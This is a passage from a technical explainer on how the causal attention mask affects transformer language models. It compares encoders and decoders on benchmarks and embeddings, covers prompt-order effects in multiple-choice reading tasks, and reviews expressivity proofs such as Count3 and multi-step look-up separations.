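| **Token added at the start** | the added token | 0% | 0% |
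| **Last token** | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| **Token added at the end** | the added token | 100% | 100% |
| **Mean** | 1 to 10, with 10% each | 10%, 20%, … 100% | 55% |
| **Weighted mean** | 1 to 10, rising from 1.8% to 18.2% | 10%, 20%, … 100% | 70% |

In a bidirectional encoder, every entry in the last two columns would be 100%. Longer texts lower both averages slightly. The mean is $(n+1)/2n$, which approaches one half, and the weighted mean is $(2n+1)/3n$, which approaches two thirds.

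Both means favour the beginning of the text. The first token can influence all ten states, and the tenth can influence only its own, which makes up 10% of the mean and 18% of the weighted mean. If a review of 100 tokens ends in "good" and someone changes that last token to "bad", 99 of the states stay exactly as they were. The mean changes by

$$\frac{h'_{100} - h_{100}}{100}$$

where $h_{100}$ and $h'_{100}$ are the last state before and after the change. In an encoder, all 100 states could respond to the new word.

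Last-token pooling uses a state that can attend to the whole text, but that state doesn't necessarily encode all of it. Next-token prediction trains the last state to help predict what comes next, which after "The bank was muddy" may be little more than a full stop. The state also starts from the embedding of the last token, so its starting point changes with the text's last word. Adding an end token gives every text the same last token, and fine-tuning can then train that token's state to summarize the text.

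In practice last-token pooling has mostly won. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites earlier research in which mean pooling, weighted or not, worked less well than last-token pooling for embedding models with causal attention. It gives the same explanation as the table: earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, which biases the average. It also names a weakness of last-token pooling, a recency bias toward the end of the text. (The comparison changes if the model receives the text twice, since every position in the second copy can read the whole of the first.)

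### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

A summary at the end can draw on every token, but the causal mask may still make it worse. Comparing BERT with GPT doesn't show whether it does, because Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on more text and in larger batches than Radford and colleagues used for GPT. Several groups have therefore trained both kinds of model on the same data.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. Its Ettin models come in pairs at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers, the same training data in the same order and nearly the same training recipe, but they differ in the mask and the training task that goes with it. Most of the models trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest pair on a third of that.

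The encoders outscored the decoders at every size, both on MNLI and on finding relevant passages for web searches. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored 91.3% on MNLI and the decoder 88.2%. On the search test, which gives up to 100 points for putting the relevant passages near the top, the encoder scored 42.2 and the decoder 39.9. From 68 million parameters upwards, each encoder also matched or beat the next larger decoder on both tests. For example, the 400-million encoder beat the 1-billion decoder, which scored 89.9% on MNLI and 41.7 on the search test. The decoders did better on a set of tests for text generators, where the largest decoder scored 59.0 and the largest encoder 50.7.

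For *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with between 210 million and 1 billion parameters, most of them on 100 billion tokens of English web text. Some models learned next-token prediction with a causal mask, some learned to recover hidden tokens without one, and some did first one and then the other. The researchers then fine-tuned all of them without the causal mask, so every position could read the whole text, and used mean pooling for classification. The experiment therefore measures the lasting effect of causal training on the weights, not how well a causal model can summarise a text at its last position.

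The effect depended on the task. At 1 billion parameters, causal training made almost no difference to finding names in a text, where both types of model scored about 92.5. In search, the causally trained model scored slightly lower, at 78.7 against 80.0. On three classification tests it averaged 82.7% against 88.2%, and on questions whose answer is a passage or a name in a given text it averaged 44.5 against 70.3.

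Four of these studies include MNLI, so it is possible to put their results side by side:

| Study | Parameters | Trained without a mask | Trained with a causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | 110 million | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| Lewis and colleagues | similar to the smaller BERT | 83.5% | 80.1% |
| Weller and colleagues | 150 million | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| Weller and colleagues | 1 billion | 91.8% | 89.9% |
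| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | 210 million | 78.7% | 74.6% |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | 1 billion | 84.4% | 71.9% |

The figures for Devlin and colleagues come from the versions without next-sentence prediction, so that the two models differ as little as possible. The figures for Lewis and colleagues come from a side experiment with a plain language model and a plain masked language model, not from BART itself.

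The gap is between 2 and 4 points in five of the six rows. In the last row it is 12.5 points, and the fine-tuning may explain part of that. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues allowed at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, so each model saw no more than 32,000 of MNLI's roughly 390,000 training examples. Within that limit, the causally trained models had to both learn the task and adapt to working without the causal mask. Weller and colleagues trained on the full set up to four times and tried 160 combinations of settings per model.

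None of these studies isolates the mask. In each one, the encoder and the decoder also had different training tasks, and the tasks alone can make a difference. Weller and colleagues took their finished encoder with 400 million parameters and trained it for another 50 billion tokens as a causal model. It then scored 89.4% on MNLI, compared with 88.2% for the decoder that had been causal from the start and 91.3% for the original encoder. Its early training without a mask seems to have left something useful in the weights, although it had also trained for longer than either. (The reverse conversion, from decoder to encoder, nearly closed the gap in search at 1 billion parameters but not the gap on MNLI.)

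Which model does better also depends on the amount of training. In the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues at 610 million parameters, the causal model averaged 78.6% on the classification tests after 5,000 steps, against 72.5% for the model trained to recover hidden tokens. After 40,000 steps the causal model was behind, with 83.5% against 86.4%. It probably led early because next-token prediction provides a training signal at every token, while the other task provided one only at the 40% of tokens hidden in this comparison.

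### Embedding models that keep the mask

The strongest evidence that causal masking does not greatly harm performance comes from text embedding. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a text, made so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Search engines and chatbots use these vectors to find relevant documents. The standard set of tests, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), covers search, classification, clustering and several other tasks.

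The Qwen3 Embedding models, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, clearly show that a causal mask need not seriously damage a summary of the whole text. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) reports that the developers started from the ordinary Qwen3 language models and kept the causal attention. They append an end token to each text and use its last-layer state as the embedding, as the first GPT did. A year later the largest version was still among the leaders. *Bekko Embedding* (July 2026), an article about very small embedding models, lists Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Nemotron-3-Embed-8B and pplx-embed-v1-4b as the stronger models to use when there is enough computing power.

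Qwen3-Embedding-8B keeps the causal mask, but other highly ranked embedding models built from language models may not, because developers can remove the mask during conversion. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues note that causal models later adapted to recover hidden tokens had also reached the top of MTEB, so the leading models have included both designs.

A read-out at the end can work this well because training also shapes what earlier positions store. Embedding models usually learn from pairs of texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training pulls the two embeddings together and pushes them away from those of unrelated texts. With last-token pooling, the loss depends directly on only one state per text, but the gradient also reaches the earlier positions, as it does in next-token prediction. The model can therefore learn to store information there that is useful for computing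 the final state.

A ranking can't show how much the mask lowers performance, because the models differ in many other ways. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) describes a 677-million-parameter model that averages 71.7 on the English version of MTEB. Its developers started from the smallest Qwen3 language model and trained it partly to imitate Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The 1-billion-parameter Ettin encoder averages 60.4 on the same benchmark, even though it is larger and never had a causal mask. Weller and colleagues trained it for embedding on a single collection of web searches, to compare architectures rather than to get the highest score. The 11-point difference from training is several times the roughly 2 points that separated their encoders from their decoders in search.

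Weller and colleagues think scale explains the rankings. The leading models at the time had at least 7 billion parameters, and there were no encoders of that size for comparison. From their own results, they predict that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would probably beat those models. This extrapolates well beyond the models they trained. The encoder's lead also shrank between 400 million and 1 billion parameters, from 3.1 to 1.9 points on MNLI and from 2.3 to 1.7 in search, which is some reason for caution. But the largest pair had less training data, so it isn't clear whether the lead would keep shrinking in larger models.

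## What is lost when earlier states are computed without the later text

The causal mask can limit a decoder-only model even when the model answers from the last position, which can attend to the whole text. Above the first layer, that position attends to hidden states that the model computed without the text following each of them. Any comparison between early and late text therefore has to take place at the later positions. In experiments with multiple-choice questions, putting the passage after the answer options instead of before them lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

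### Comparing an option with a passage

Suppose a prompt contains a passage in which Anna puts her keys down beside the stove, and a question about where she left them, with four options: in the car, in the kitchen, at school or at the office. If the passage comes first, "kitchen" can attend to "stove", and its hidden state can record that this option fits. The other options' tokens can attend to the passage at the same time, each with its own queries. The last position then only has to find the option that fits best.

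If the passage comes last, the state at "kitchen" is the same whether Anna put her keys beside a stove or a steering wheel. With *C* for the passage (the context), *Q* for the question and *O* for the options, the options' hidden states are

$$\text{passage first: } h_O = f(C,Q,O) \qquad\qquad \text{passage last: } h_O = f(Q,O)$$

The last position can still attend to both "kitchen" and "stove", so the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer. But the states at the option tokens were computed without the passage, so they don't include any comparison with it. The model can make some of that comparison at the passage's tokens, which come after the options and can attend to them. It has to make the rest at the few tokens at the end of the prompt, for all four options.

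Later tokens also have a limited number of layers in which to make the comparison. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes a similar problem with two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Danube begins?" The models usually found the country in their lower layers and used it in their upper layers to find the capital. When a model failed, the researchers suspected that it had found the country too late, in layers that no longer held the knowledge needed for the second step. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer, which suggests that a model can run out of layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead explains this result by proposing that the copied state makes the early layers more likely to recall the final answer. Neither explanation comes from tests of prompt order, so a shortage of layers is only a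 possible reason why late comparisons fail.

### The passage before or after the options

Researchers knew that the order of a prompt affected accuracy before they could explain why. In *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) gave nine language models a passage and a question about it. Average accuracy was 49.9% with the passage first and 36.4% with the question first. The difference was largest for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on questions that people had typed into Google. It scored 64.5% with the passage first and 33.3% with the question first. But on a set of deliberately difficult questions, GPT-J did slightly better with the question first. The question-first prompts also ended with the passage and had no cue to answer, so some models may have continued the passage instead of answering.

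Ok and Lee removed that problem by ending every prompt with the same request for a letter from A to D. They tested 21 decoder-only models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt had two versions, one with the passage before the question and options and one with the passage after them. They counted whichever of the four letters had the highest next-token probability as the model's answer.

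| Dataset | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LogiQA** (logic problems from a civil service exam) | 39.1% | 33.0% | 6.1 |
| **SciQ** (science questions with a short passage) | 94.1% | 86.9% | 7.2 |
| **RACE-M** (English reading, middle school) | 74.3% | 49.6% | 24.7 |
| **RACE-H** (English reading, high school) | 69.5% | 48.8% | 20.7 |
| **Average** | 69.26% | 54.54% | 14.72 |

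The gap is largest on the two reading tests, where the answers depend most on the passage. Many SciQ questions can be answered from general knowledge. On LogiQA, guessing would score 25%, so the weaker models had little accuracy to lose.

On average over the four datasets, each of the 21 models scored between 10.0 and 18.6 points higher when the passage came first. This gap did not shrink with model size. Among the Llama models without instruction tuning, it was 10.0 points at 1 billion parameters, 15.0 at 3 billion and 16.7 at 8 billion. The smallest model may have had a smaller gap only because it was worse at the questions in either order.

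### Unfamiliar prompts and forgotten options

The mask is only one possible explanation for the gap. The models might have been trained on fewer prompts that end with a passage, or they might not retain the options until the end of the prompt. Ok and Lee tested both of these alternatives.

If fine-tuning on a particular prompt format caused the gap, the gap should be smaller in models without that training. Nine of the models came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned model trained further to follow requests. The average gap was 14.70 points for the base models and 14.12 for the instruction-tuned ones.

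The researchers also put solved examples in the prompt, in the same passage-last order, to familiarise the models with the format. Five examples raised average accuracy from 54.54% to 57.63%, still more than 11 points below the passage-first result. Qwen3-0.6B gained 11 points, but a few models got slightly worse.

Forgetting the options doesn't explain the gap either. In a recall test, the models reproduced the options correctly 93.5% of the time when the passage came first and 94.7% when it came last, the order that produced the worse answers.

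These tests do not rule out one version of the first explanation. Base and instruction-tuned models share their pre-training, so if passages usually come before questions in the pre-training text, both would have learned this order. Five examples might be too few to change what they learned. Comparing them with other kinds of model is more useful here, because those models also learned from human-written text but do not all have a causal mask.

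### Other kinds of model

Ok and Lee ran the same questions through four sizes of Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder, with the full prompt in the encoder. The average gap between putting the passage first and putting it last was 2.30 points. The largest version scored 77.4% with the passage first and 76.0% with it last. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 81.7% and 69.0%, so it outperformed the largest Flan-T5 only when the passage came first.

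The encoder-only models had an average difference of 0.02 points, but this is not useful evidence because a model that can't do the task will score the same in any order. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT all averaged between 20% and 24%, slightly below chance. Five small Mamba models, which process text with recurrent layers instead of attention, also scored close to chance.

The more capable models give a clearer comparison. Ok and Lee tested some of them without any passage as well, which shows how much the passage helped in each position:

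| Model | How it processes text | Passage first | Passage last | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FalconMamba-7B** | recurrent, left to right | 74.0% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| **Qwen3-Next** (LogiQA only) | hybrid, left to right | 66.8% | 46.7% | 47.0% |
| **Dream-7B** | diffusion, both directions within a block | 79.6% | 78.1% | 61.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | commercial model, reasoning mode off | 87.4% | 75.5% | 66.4% |

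FalconMamba has no softmax attention, yet its gap is larger than the average for the 21 transformers. The problem therefore comes from processing text strictly from left to right, and the causal mask is one way of doing that. FalconMamba did slightly worse with the passage after the options than with no passage at all. Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, did about equally badly in both cases.

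Dream, by contrast, gained 17 points when the passage came last and 18 when it came first. In this diffusion model, the options can attend to a later passage in the same block. Dream was about as accurate as the larger decoder-only models when the passage came first, so the explanation that undermines the BERT result does not apply here. If people's writing habits alone made passage-last prompts difficult, Dream and Flan-T5 should have had trouble with them too. The comparison is imperfect because these models differ from the others in training as well as masking.

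The effect also appears in Gemini 3 Flash, so it isn't confined to small open models. The gap there was 11.8 points, mostly from the two reading tests. Unlike FalconMamba, Gemini made some use of a passage at the end, which raised its accuracy by 9 points, compared with 21 for a passage at the start.

### Changing what the options can read

Comparing models can't fully separate the mask's effect from that of their other differences, so Ok and Lee also changed what the options could attend to within a single model.

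The first test used passage-first prompts and blocked attention from the options to the passage, while the last position could still attend to everything. Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to about 42%. This is well below the 54.5% for passage-last prompts, in which the options can't attend to the passage either, so the block must also have disrupted the models in other ways. The drop is therefore weaker evidence for the proposed explanation than its size suggests.

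The 11 Qwen models lost 40 points on average, and several fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 97.8% to 24.5% on SciQ, even though it scored over 93% there with the passage last. The ten Llama and Gemma models lost 12 points on average, close to their 14-point gap between the two orders. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 16.3 points and the gap was 16.7. The Llama and Gemma results are therefore better evidence that the options' access to the passage explains most of the gap.

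Next, the researchers ran passage-last prompts but replaced the options' hidden states with those from the passage-first version, which had been computed with the passage available. This technique, called activation patching, raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average. In Qwen3-4B it recovered 16.6 of the 18.1 points lost, but in the six Llama models accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, with an average change of −1 point. States from one prompt may not fit well into another where the surrounding tokens come in a different order, so a patch that fails to raise accuracy doesn't prove that the missing information was unimportant. Still, this experiment supports the explanation for only some of the models.

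The simplest remedy was to write the options out again after the passage. The second copy can attend to the passage, and no one has to alter the model. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points on average, to about 63%, and every model improved, by between 3.8 and 14.2 points. (Repeating the whole prompt applies the same idea to any kind of text.)

Repeating the options closed a little over half the gap, leaving 6.5 points. One possible reason is that the question still comes before the passage, so its hidden states don't reflect the passage either. Another is that the last position can still attend to the first copy of the options. Ok and Lee's experiments don't show which of these matters, or whether the unusual format also lowered the models' performance.

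Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, reduced the gap by about the same amount, from an average of 14.72 points to 7.47. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so each of its tokens can attend to both the options and the passage. The model can write "she put them beside the stove, which would be in the kitchen" and attend to that sentence when it chooses a letter. In Gemini 3 Flash, the gap fell from 11.84 points to 1.97, with accuracies of 92.9% and 90.9%. Stronger models may be better at using the extra tokens, but this is a guess because the study included only one commercial model.

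### Why the order of the two matters

The causal mask alone doesn't explain why the passage-first order is better. In either order, whichever of the passage and the options comes second can attend to the first, but the first can't attend to the second. A model could in principle record at "stove" that the second option fits, and the last position could then retrieve the answer from there.

Under the passage-last order, the mask lets the passage's positions take part in comparing the passage with the options, so Ok and Lee overstate the limit when they write that all of this comparison has to happen in the final step. They also point out that the mask limits what the options' hidden states can contain but not the answer itself, since an ideal final step could make up for what those states lack. The gap therefore depends on both what the mask permits and what models have learned to do at each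 position.

Two studies suggest that models encode an evaluation of each answer option in that option's hidden states. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions without a passage. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from hidden states, to predict from the line break after each option whether the model would choose that option, and the probes learned to do so. A probe trained on school science questions was then tested on the much easier task of picking out a colour named in the prompt, and it identified the right option every time in the middle and later layers.

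A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also edited the signal. They copied its value at, for example, option A from a prompt where A was correct to option A in a prompt where another option was correct. The score for A then moved between 38% and 87% of the way back to its original level, depending on the model and on how the two prompts differed, so the model evidently used the signal to choose its answer. The probes could also predict which option the model would choose as soon as the list ended, but editing that signal at that point had almost no effect.

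In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced how models get from the options in a multiple-choice question to an answer. They gave models factual questions with a short text, placed before the options, that argued for a wrong one. In each of four model families, a few attention heads in the middle layers largely determined the answer. At the last position, these heads attended to one option and copied its identity into the hidden state there, without reasoning about the evidence.

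The misleading text worked by changing the options' hidden states. Heads in earlier layers picked up its key words and altered a single feature at the options' positions, and the copying heads then attended to the wrong option. To test this, Sun and colleagues restored one copying head's attention weights to their values from a neutral prompt and changed nothing else. In Llama 3, the probability of the correct answer rose by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 when they restored the head's whole output.

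This mechanism would explain why passage-last prompts are difficult. If the last position mostly copies the option with the strongest mark, the answer depends heavily on the information available when the options were marked. When the passage comes last, the marks can reflect only the question and general knowledge, so the model will answer much as it would without a passage. Qwen3-Next's results fit this pattern, as do FalconMamba's, although FalconMamba has no attention heads and must select its answer in some other way. Neither study of the mechanism tested prompts with text after the options, so the link to Ok and Lee's results is an inference.

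### Questions and long documents

The same effect appears when the questions have no answer options. Ok and Lee had ten of their models write short answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct one. The average was 61.2 with the passage first and 49.5 with the question first. They then added four irrelevant passages to each prompt, similar to what a chatbot gets when it searches for documents before answering. The averages fell to 39.9 and 24.7. In this last test, the gap ranged from 3 to 33 points across models, so the average gap of 15 is only a rough guide.

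Anthropic gives matching advice for its much larger Claude models. Its guide *Prompting best practices* recommends putting long documents near the top of a prompt, above the question and instructions, and states that this improves performance across all models. The advice covers recent models that reason before they answer, such as Claude Fable 5.2, but the guide gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much the order still matters for them.

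Putting the documents before the question also has a disadvantage, because the model computes their hidden states without access to the question and can't select the details it will need. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) tested this by placing the question both before and after the material. One task was to look up an entry in a list of random codes, each paired with another random code. When the code to look up appeared only after the list, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on 300 pairs fell as low as 45.6%, depending on the pair's position. When the code also appeared before the list, the model found the right pair every time.

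With the code at the start, the model can attend to it from each list entry and check for a match. The result shows that models can make useful comparisons at the positions of later text, at least when looking for an exact copy. A model would also need to make such comparisons to answer well from a passage placed after the options.

The improvement did not carry over when the same researchers asked models to answer an ordinary question from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Repeating the question at the start let the models attend to it while processing every document, but this barely changed the results. Accuracy rose slightly when the relevant document came first and fell slightly when it came later.

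## What has been proved about causal and bidirectional models

Trained models usually differ in more than the mask, so experiments can rarely isolate its effect. A proof can isolate it by establishing what a network could compute with the best possible weights. A network of a given size can express a function if some choice of weights gives the right output for every input. Proving that an encoder can express a function that a decoder of the same size can't requires finding weights that work for the encoder and showing that every choice of weights for the decoder fails on at least one input. This definition doesn't involve training, so a model may be able to express a function but never learn it.

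Ewer and colleagues use an encoder that reprocesses the whole text for each new token. To compare it with a decoder, they look only at the last position, so that both networks take the text so far and return one output.

### One layer and two layers

With one layer, the mask does not change this output, because the last position attends to every position in both networks and the keys and values are computed directly from the token vectors. In the three-number example, the last state after one layer was 2.33 with or without the mask.

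With two layers, the last position reads first-layer states that the mask has changed, and the example gave 1.61 with the mask and 2.33 without it. This shows only that the same weights give different results with and without the mask; other weights might make up for the difference. Ewer and colleagues proved that, whatever the weights, some functions can be computed only with the mask and others only without it.

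A two-layer decoder in which each position averages all the states it can attend to and adds the result to its own state computes a function that no encoder can express. Its output is $4x_1$ after one token $x_1$ and $(7x_1 + 9x_2)/4$ after two tokens, and these are equal only if $x_1 = x_2$. If some encoder matched this decoder on every input, it would need different position vectors $p_1$ and $p_2$, because the decoder's output after three tokens depends on the order of the first two. There would then be two different tokens for which $x_1 + p_1 = x_2 + p_2$. Given these tokens, the encoder would receive the same vector twice, and averaging a vector with itself changes nothing, so its output would be the same after one token as after two. The decoder's output changes because the tokens differ, so the encoder can't match it.

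The proof in the other direction uses a similar trick, with an encoder made by removing the mask from the averaging network. If a decoder has different position vectors $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the first two positions, the tokens $0$ and $p_1 - p_2$ become identical once those vectors are added, so the decoder gives the same output at both positions. The encoder gives 0 after the first token and a nonzero value after the second.

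Both theorems require exact equality and allow any vector as a token, so there is always a token that cancels out a position vector. A real vocabulary is finite and may not contain such a token. The second theorem also doesn't cover decoders without position vectors.

Which design is more powerful depends on such details. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) reviews results for networks with fixed numerical precision and no position vectors. Such an encoder can detect which tokens occur and count them up to some limit, but it can't detect their order. A decoder can detect some facts about order, because each position attends only to what came before. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) finds that even the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers can affect what such a decoder can compute.

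Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, nevertheless call encoders strictly more powerful. Their claim concerns yes-or-no questions about strings from a finite alphabet, for networks that have position vectors and generate no intermediate text. Ewer and colleagues' theorems are about exact numerical outputs, so the two claims are compatible.

### The Count3 task

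Ewer and colleagues also designed a task, Count3, that should be easy for an encoder and hard for a decoder. Given whole numbers $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, it counts the pairs whose sum, together with the last number, is a multiple of *n*:

$$\text{Count3}(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \left|\{(i,j) : x_i + x_j + x_n \equiv 0 \ (\text{mod } n)\}\right| \bmod n$$

The pairs are ordered, and a number may be paired with itself. The final "mod *n*" keeps only the remainder when the count is divided by *n*.

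In the list 1, 0, 2, 2, *n* is 4 and the last number is 2, so a pair counts if its sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The 1 paired with itself counts, and so does the 0 paired with either 2 in either order, which makes five pairs. Dividing 5 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so the next number is 1.

The list is now 1, 0, 2, 2, 1. Since *n* is 5 and the last number is 1, a pair's sum must leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Only the four ordered pairs of 2s qualify, so the next number is 4. None of the five pairs that counted in the previous step still counts.

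An encoder recomputes every position at each step, so every position can first look up *n* and the last number. Each position then counts its own partners, and the last position adds up the counts. The number of layers needed doesn't depend on the length of the list. In a decoder, the states at earlier positions can't depend on *n* or the last number.

Ewer and colleagues argue that in decoders with hidden states of a fixed size, the number of layers must grow in proportion to *n*. Their argument relies on an unproved conjecture that every algorithm for Count3 either takes about *n*² steps after it learns the last number or stores about *n* values that are useful only for that particular *n*. Two simple algorithms fit this conjecture. One checks all the pairs, and the other makes a table of how often each remainder occurs and uses it to look up each number's partners.

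A decoder with *L* layers does work proportional to *nL* for the last token, so *n*² steps would require *L* to grow with *n*. Using tables doesn't help, because the decoder would need a new one at every length. Together the tables would hold about *n*² values, but the cache holds only a number proportional to *nL*.

As worded, the conjecture is too strong. An algorithm can fill the table √*n* remainders at a time, going through the list again for each part. For 10,000 numbers, this takes a table of 100 entries and about 2 million steps, compared with 10,000 entries for the full table or 100 million steps to check every pair. The lower bound therefore lacks a valid proof, though a weaker version may hold. If the number of steps multiplied by the number of stored values must be at least about *n*², the same reasoning would still show that the depth has to grow with √*n*.

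### What models learned in practice

In the Count3 experiments, each list began with 16 random numbers from 0 to 63, then followed the rule to a length of 64. A small encoder learned to continue the lists almost perfectly. Decoders learned something about which numbers were likely but did not learn the rule. A prefix model, which had no causal mask on the first 16 numbers, did slightly better than the decoders but also failed. BERT, fine-tuned as an encoder to predict one number at a time, learned faster and became more accurate than the small encoder.

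Ewer and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B with the rule's program in the prompt, but neither learned to produce the lists. The prompt format was probably not the problem, because Llama did learn a simpler task, Count2, from the same kind of prompt. Count2 counts single numbers, rather than pairs, whose sum with the last number is a multiple of *n*.

A decoder can handle some tasks involving three numbers. In Match3', the model must determine whether any pair adds up with the *first* number to a multiple of 128. A six-layer decoder got 99.92% of whole sequences right, and an encoder of the same size got 99.50%. Every position can read the first number, and 128 never changes, so the decoder can reuse its earlier work. This fits the explanation that Count3 is hard because the relevant information comes last. But Match3' also requires only detecting a pair rather than counting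 pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the information appears.

The decoders may have been able to express Count3 at this length but failed to learn it. The lists contain only 64 possible values, and the hidden states of the medium-sized models have 384 numbers, so the last position has room to record how often each value occurs. A large enough feed-forward network could calculate the answer from that.

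On ordinary web text, the encoder's advantage was much smaller. It reached a perplexity of 104.6, compared with 110.5 for the decoder. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

### Looking things up in sequence

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a separation between encoders and decoders without relying on any unproved conjecture. Their task is a chain of table look-ups. Suppose a prompt contains, in this order, a table of the town where each person lived in each year, a table of the clerk who handled each order, an order number, and a year. To answer where the clerk for that order lived in that year, the model has to find the clerk first and then the town.

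With *L* tables there are *L* look-ups, each of which needs the result of the one before:

$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell)$$

Here $i_0$ is the starting point (the order number), $z_1,\ldots,z_L$ are the tables, and $w_1,\ldots,w_{L-1}$ are extra details such as the year, all contained in the last token. The tables come in reverse order of use, so the prompt starts with the one needed last.

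A decoder can do this with one more layer than there are tables. In the example, the order number's position looks up the clerk in the first layer. The last position, which holds the year, retrieves the clerk's name in the second layer and looks up the town in the third.

A decoder would need a shortcut to do this with two layers. The clerk table comes after the town table, so each clerk's entry could look up that clerk's town in advance. But the year hasn't appeared yet, so the entry would have to store a town for every possible year, and with enough years these towns don't fit into a hidden state.

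In an encoder, every table entry can attend to the year, so an entry in the clerk table needs to find only one town. With more tables, the encoder can join neighbouring look-ups into pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on. The number of layers it needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of *L*. For a similar task, *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives an exact figure of $1 + \log_2 k$ unmasked layers for *k* functions, or 11 layers for 1,024 functions.

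The task is hard for a decoder because the year comes so late. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) describes a training task with five tables, also in reverse order of use, but with no extra detail at the end. At tokens in the second table, the model has to predict $f_1(f_2(j))$, where $f_1$ is the first table in the prompt, and at tokens in later tables it has to combine more functions. The mask allows this because each token's prefix contains everything needed for the prediction. In Chen and colleagues' task, writing the whole prompt twice would have a similar effect, since every table entry in the second copy comes after the year.

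### The communication argument

To rule out all other shortcuts as well, Chen and colleagues described the decoder as a communication game. Each player holds one part of the prompt, and there is one round for each layer. In each round, every player sends the information it has to the players with earlier parts, and each of them sends back a reply. A reply may contain at most 2*Hdp* bits for each token in the recipient's part, where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the number of entries in each head's vectors and *p* the number of bits per entry.

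In the game, the player who asks keeps the replies, but the earlier players forget what they were asked. This represents the causal mask, which keeps later queries from changing earlier states.

The proof then uses the fact that a long table can be filled in more ways than short replies can distinguish. Chen and colleagues show, round by round, that many versions of the early tables always lead to the same replies. After *L* rounds, the last player has received identical messages for two versions of a table that require different answers, so it gets at least one wrong. The proof depends on the forgetting, because if the players with early tables could remember requests, they would find out the year and could tailor later replies to it.

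The resulting theorem states that a decoder with *L* layers can't solve the task with *L* tables if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where *n* is the length of the prompt. The product *Hdp*, often called the width, therefore has to grow at least as fast as a fixed power of *n*. With *L* + 1 layers, a decoder needs a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log *n*. The same is true of an encoder with about log *L* layers.

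Chen and colleagues' method doesn't give a similar limit for encoders, because without the mask the earlier players would remember messages from later ones. They show that proving such a limit for encoders would answer major open questions about the power of simple circuits, which may be why nobody has done it.

Later papers have extended the theorem. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) applies it to hybrids that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute and can run as a recurrent layer. Small hybrids with *L* − 1 ordinary layers can't solve the task with *L* tables, even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers follow each ordinary one. For two tables, this rules out a small hybrid with one ordinary layer followed by 4,096 linear ones. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, used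 the theorem to find a function that very shallow quantum circuits can compute but fixed-depth decoders can compute only if their width grows as a power of *n*.

### Long prompts and extra layers

The theorem describes how width must grow with prompt length, but its bound is too weak to constrain models of practical size. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. A model with hidden states of 768 numbers, at 16 bits each, has a width of 12,288. The theorem would rule out such a two-layer model only for prompts of about 10^1,047 tokens or more. Real two-layer models may fail on much shorter prompts, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

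Theorists allow inputs of any length because a fixed maximum length would leave only finitely many possible inputs, and many differences between kinds of problem would then disappear (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*).

Adding one layer to the decoder removes the barrier for a given number of tables. A large chatbot has dozens of layers, so the theorem doesn't rule out its answering the two-step question about the clerk. But the barrier returns if the prompt has as many tables as the model has layers.

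The result also changes if the decoder can be as large as needed. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) shows that if the prompt gives the beginning and end of a text, a large enough decoder can approximate any probability distribution for the missing middle as closely as desired, up to a fixed maximum length. Putting the end before the middle gives the decoder information that the mask would otherwise hide.

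### What chain of thought adds

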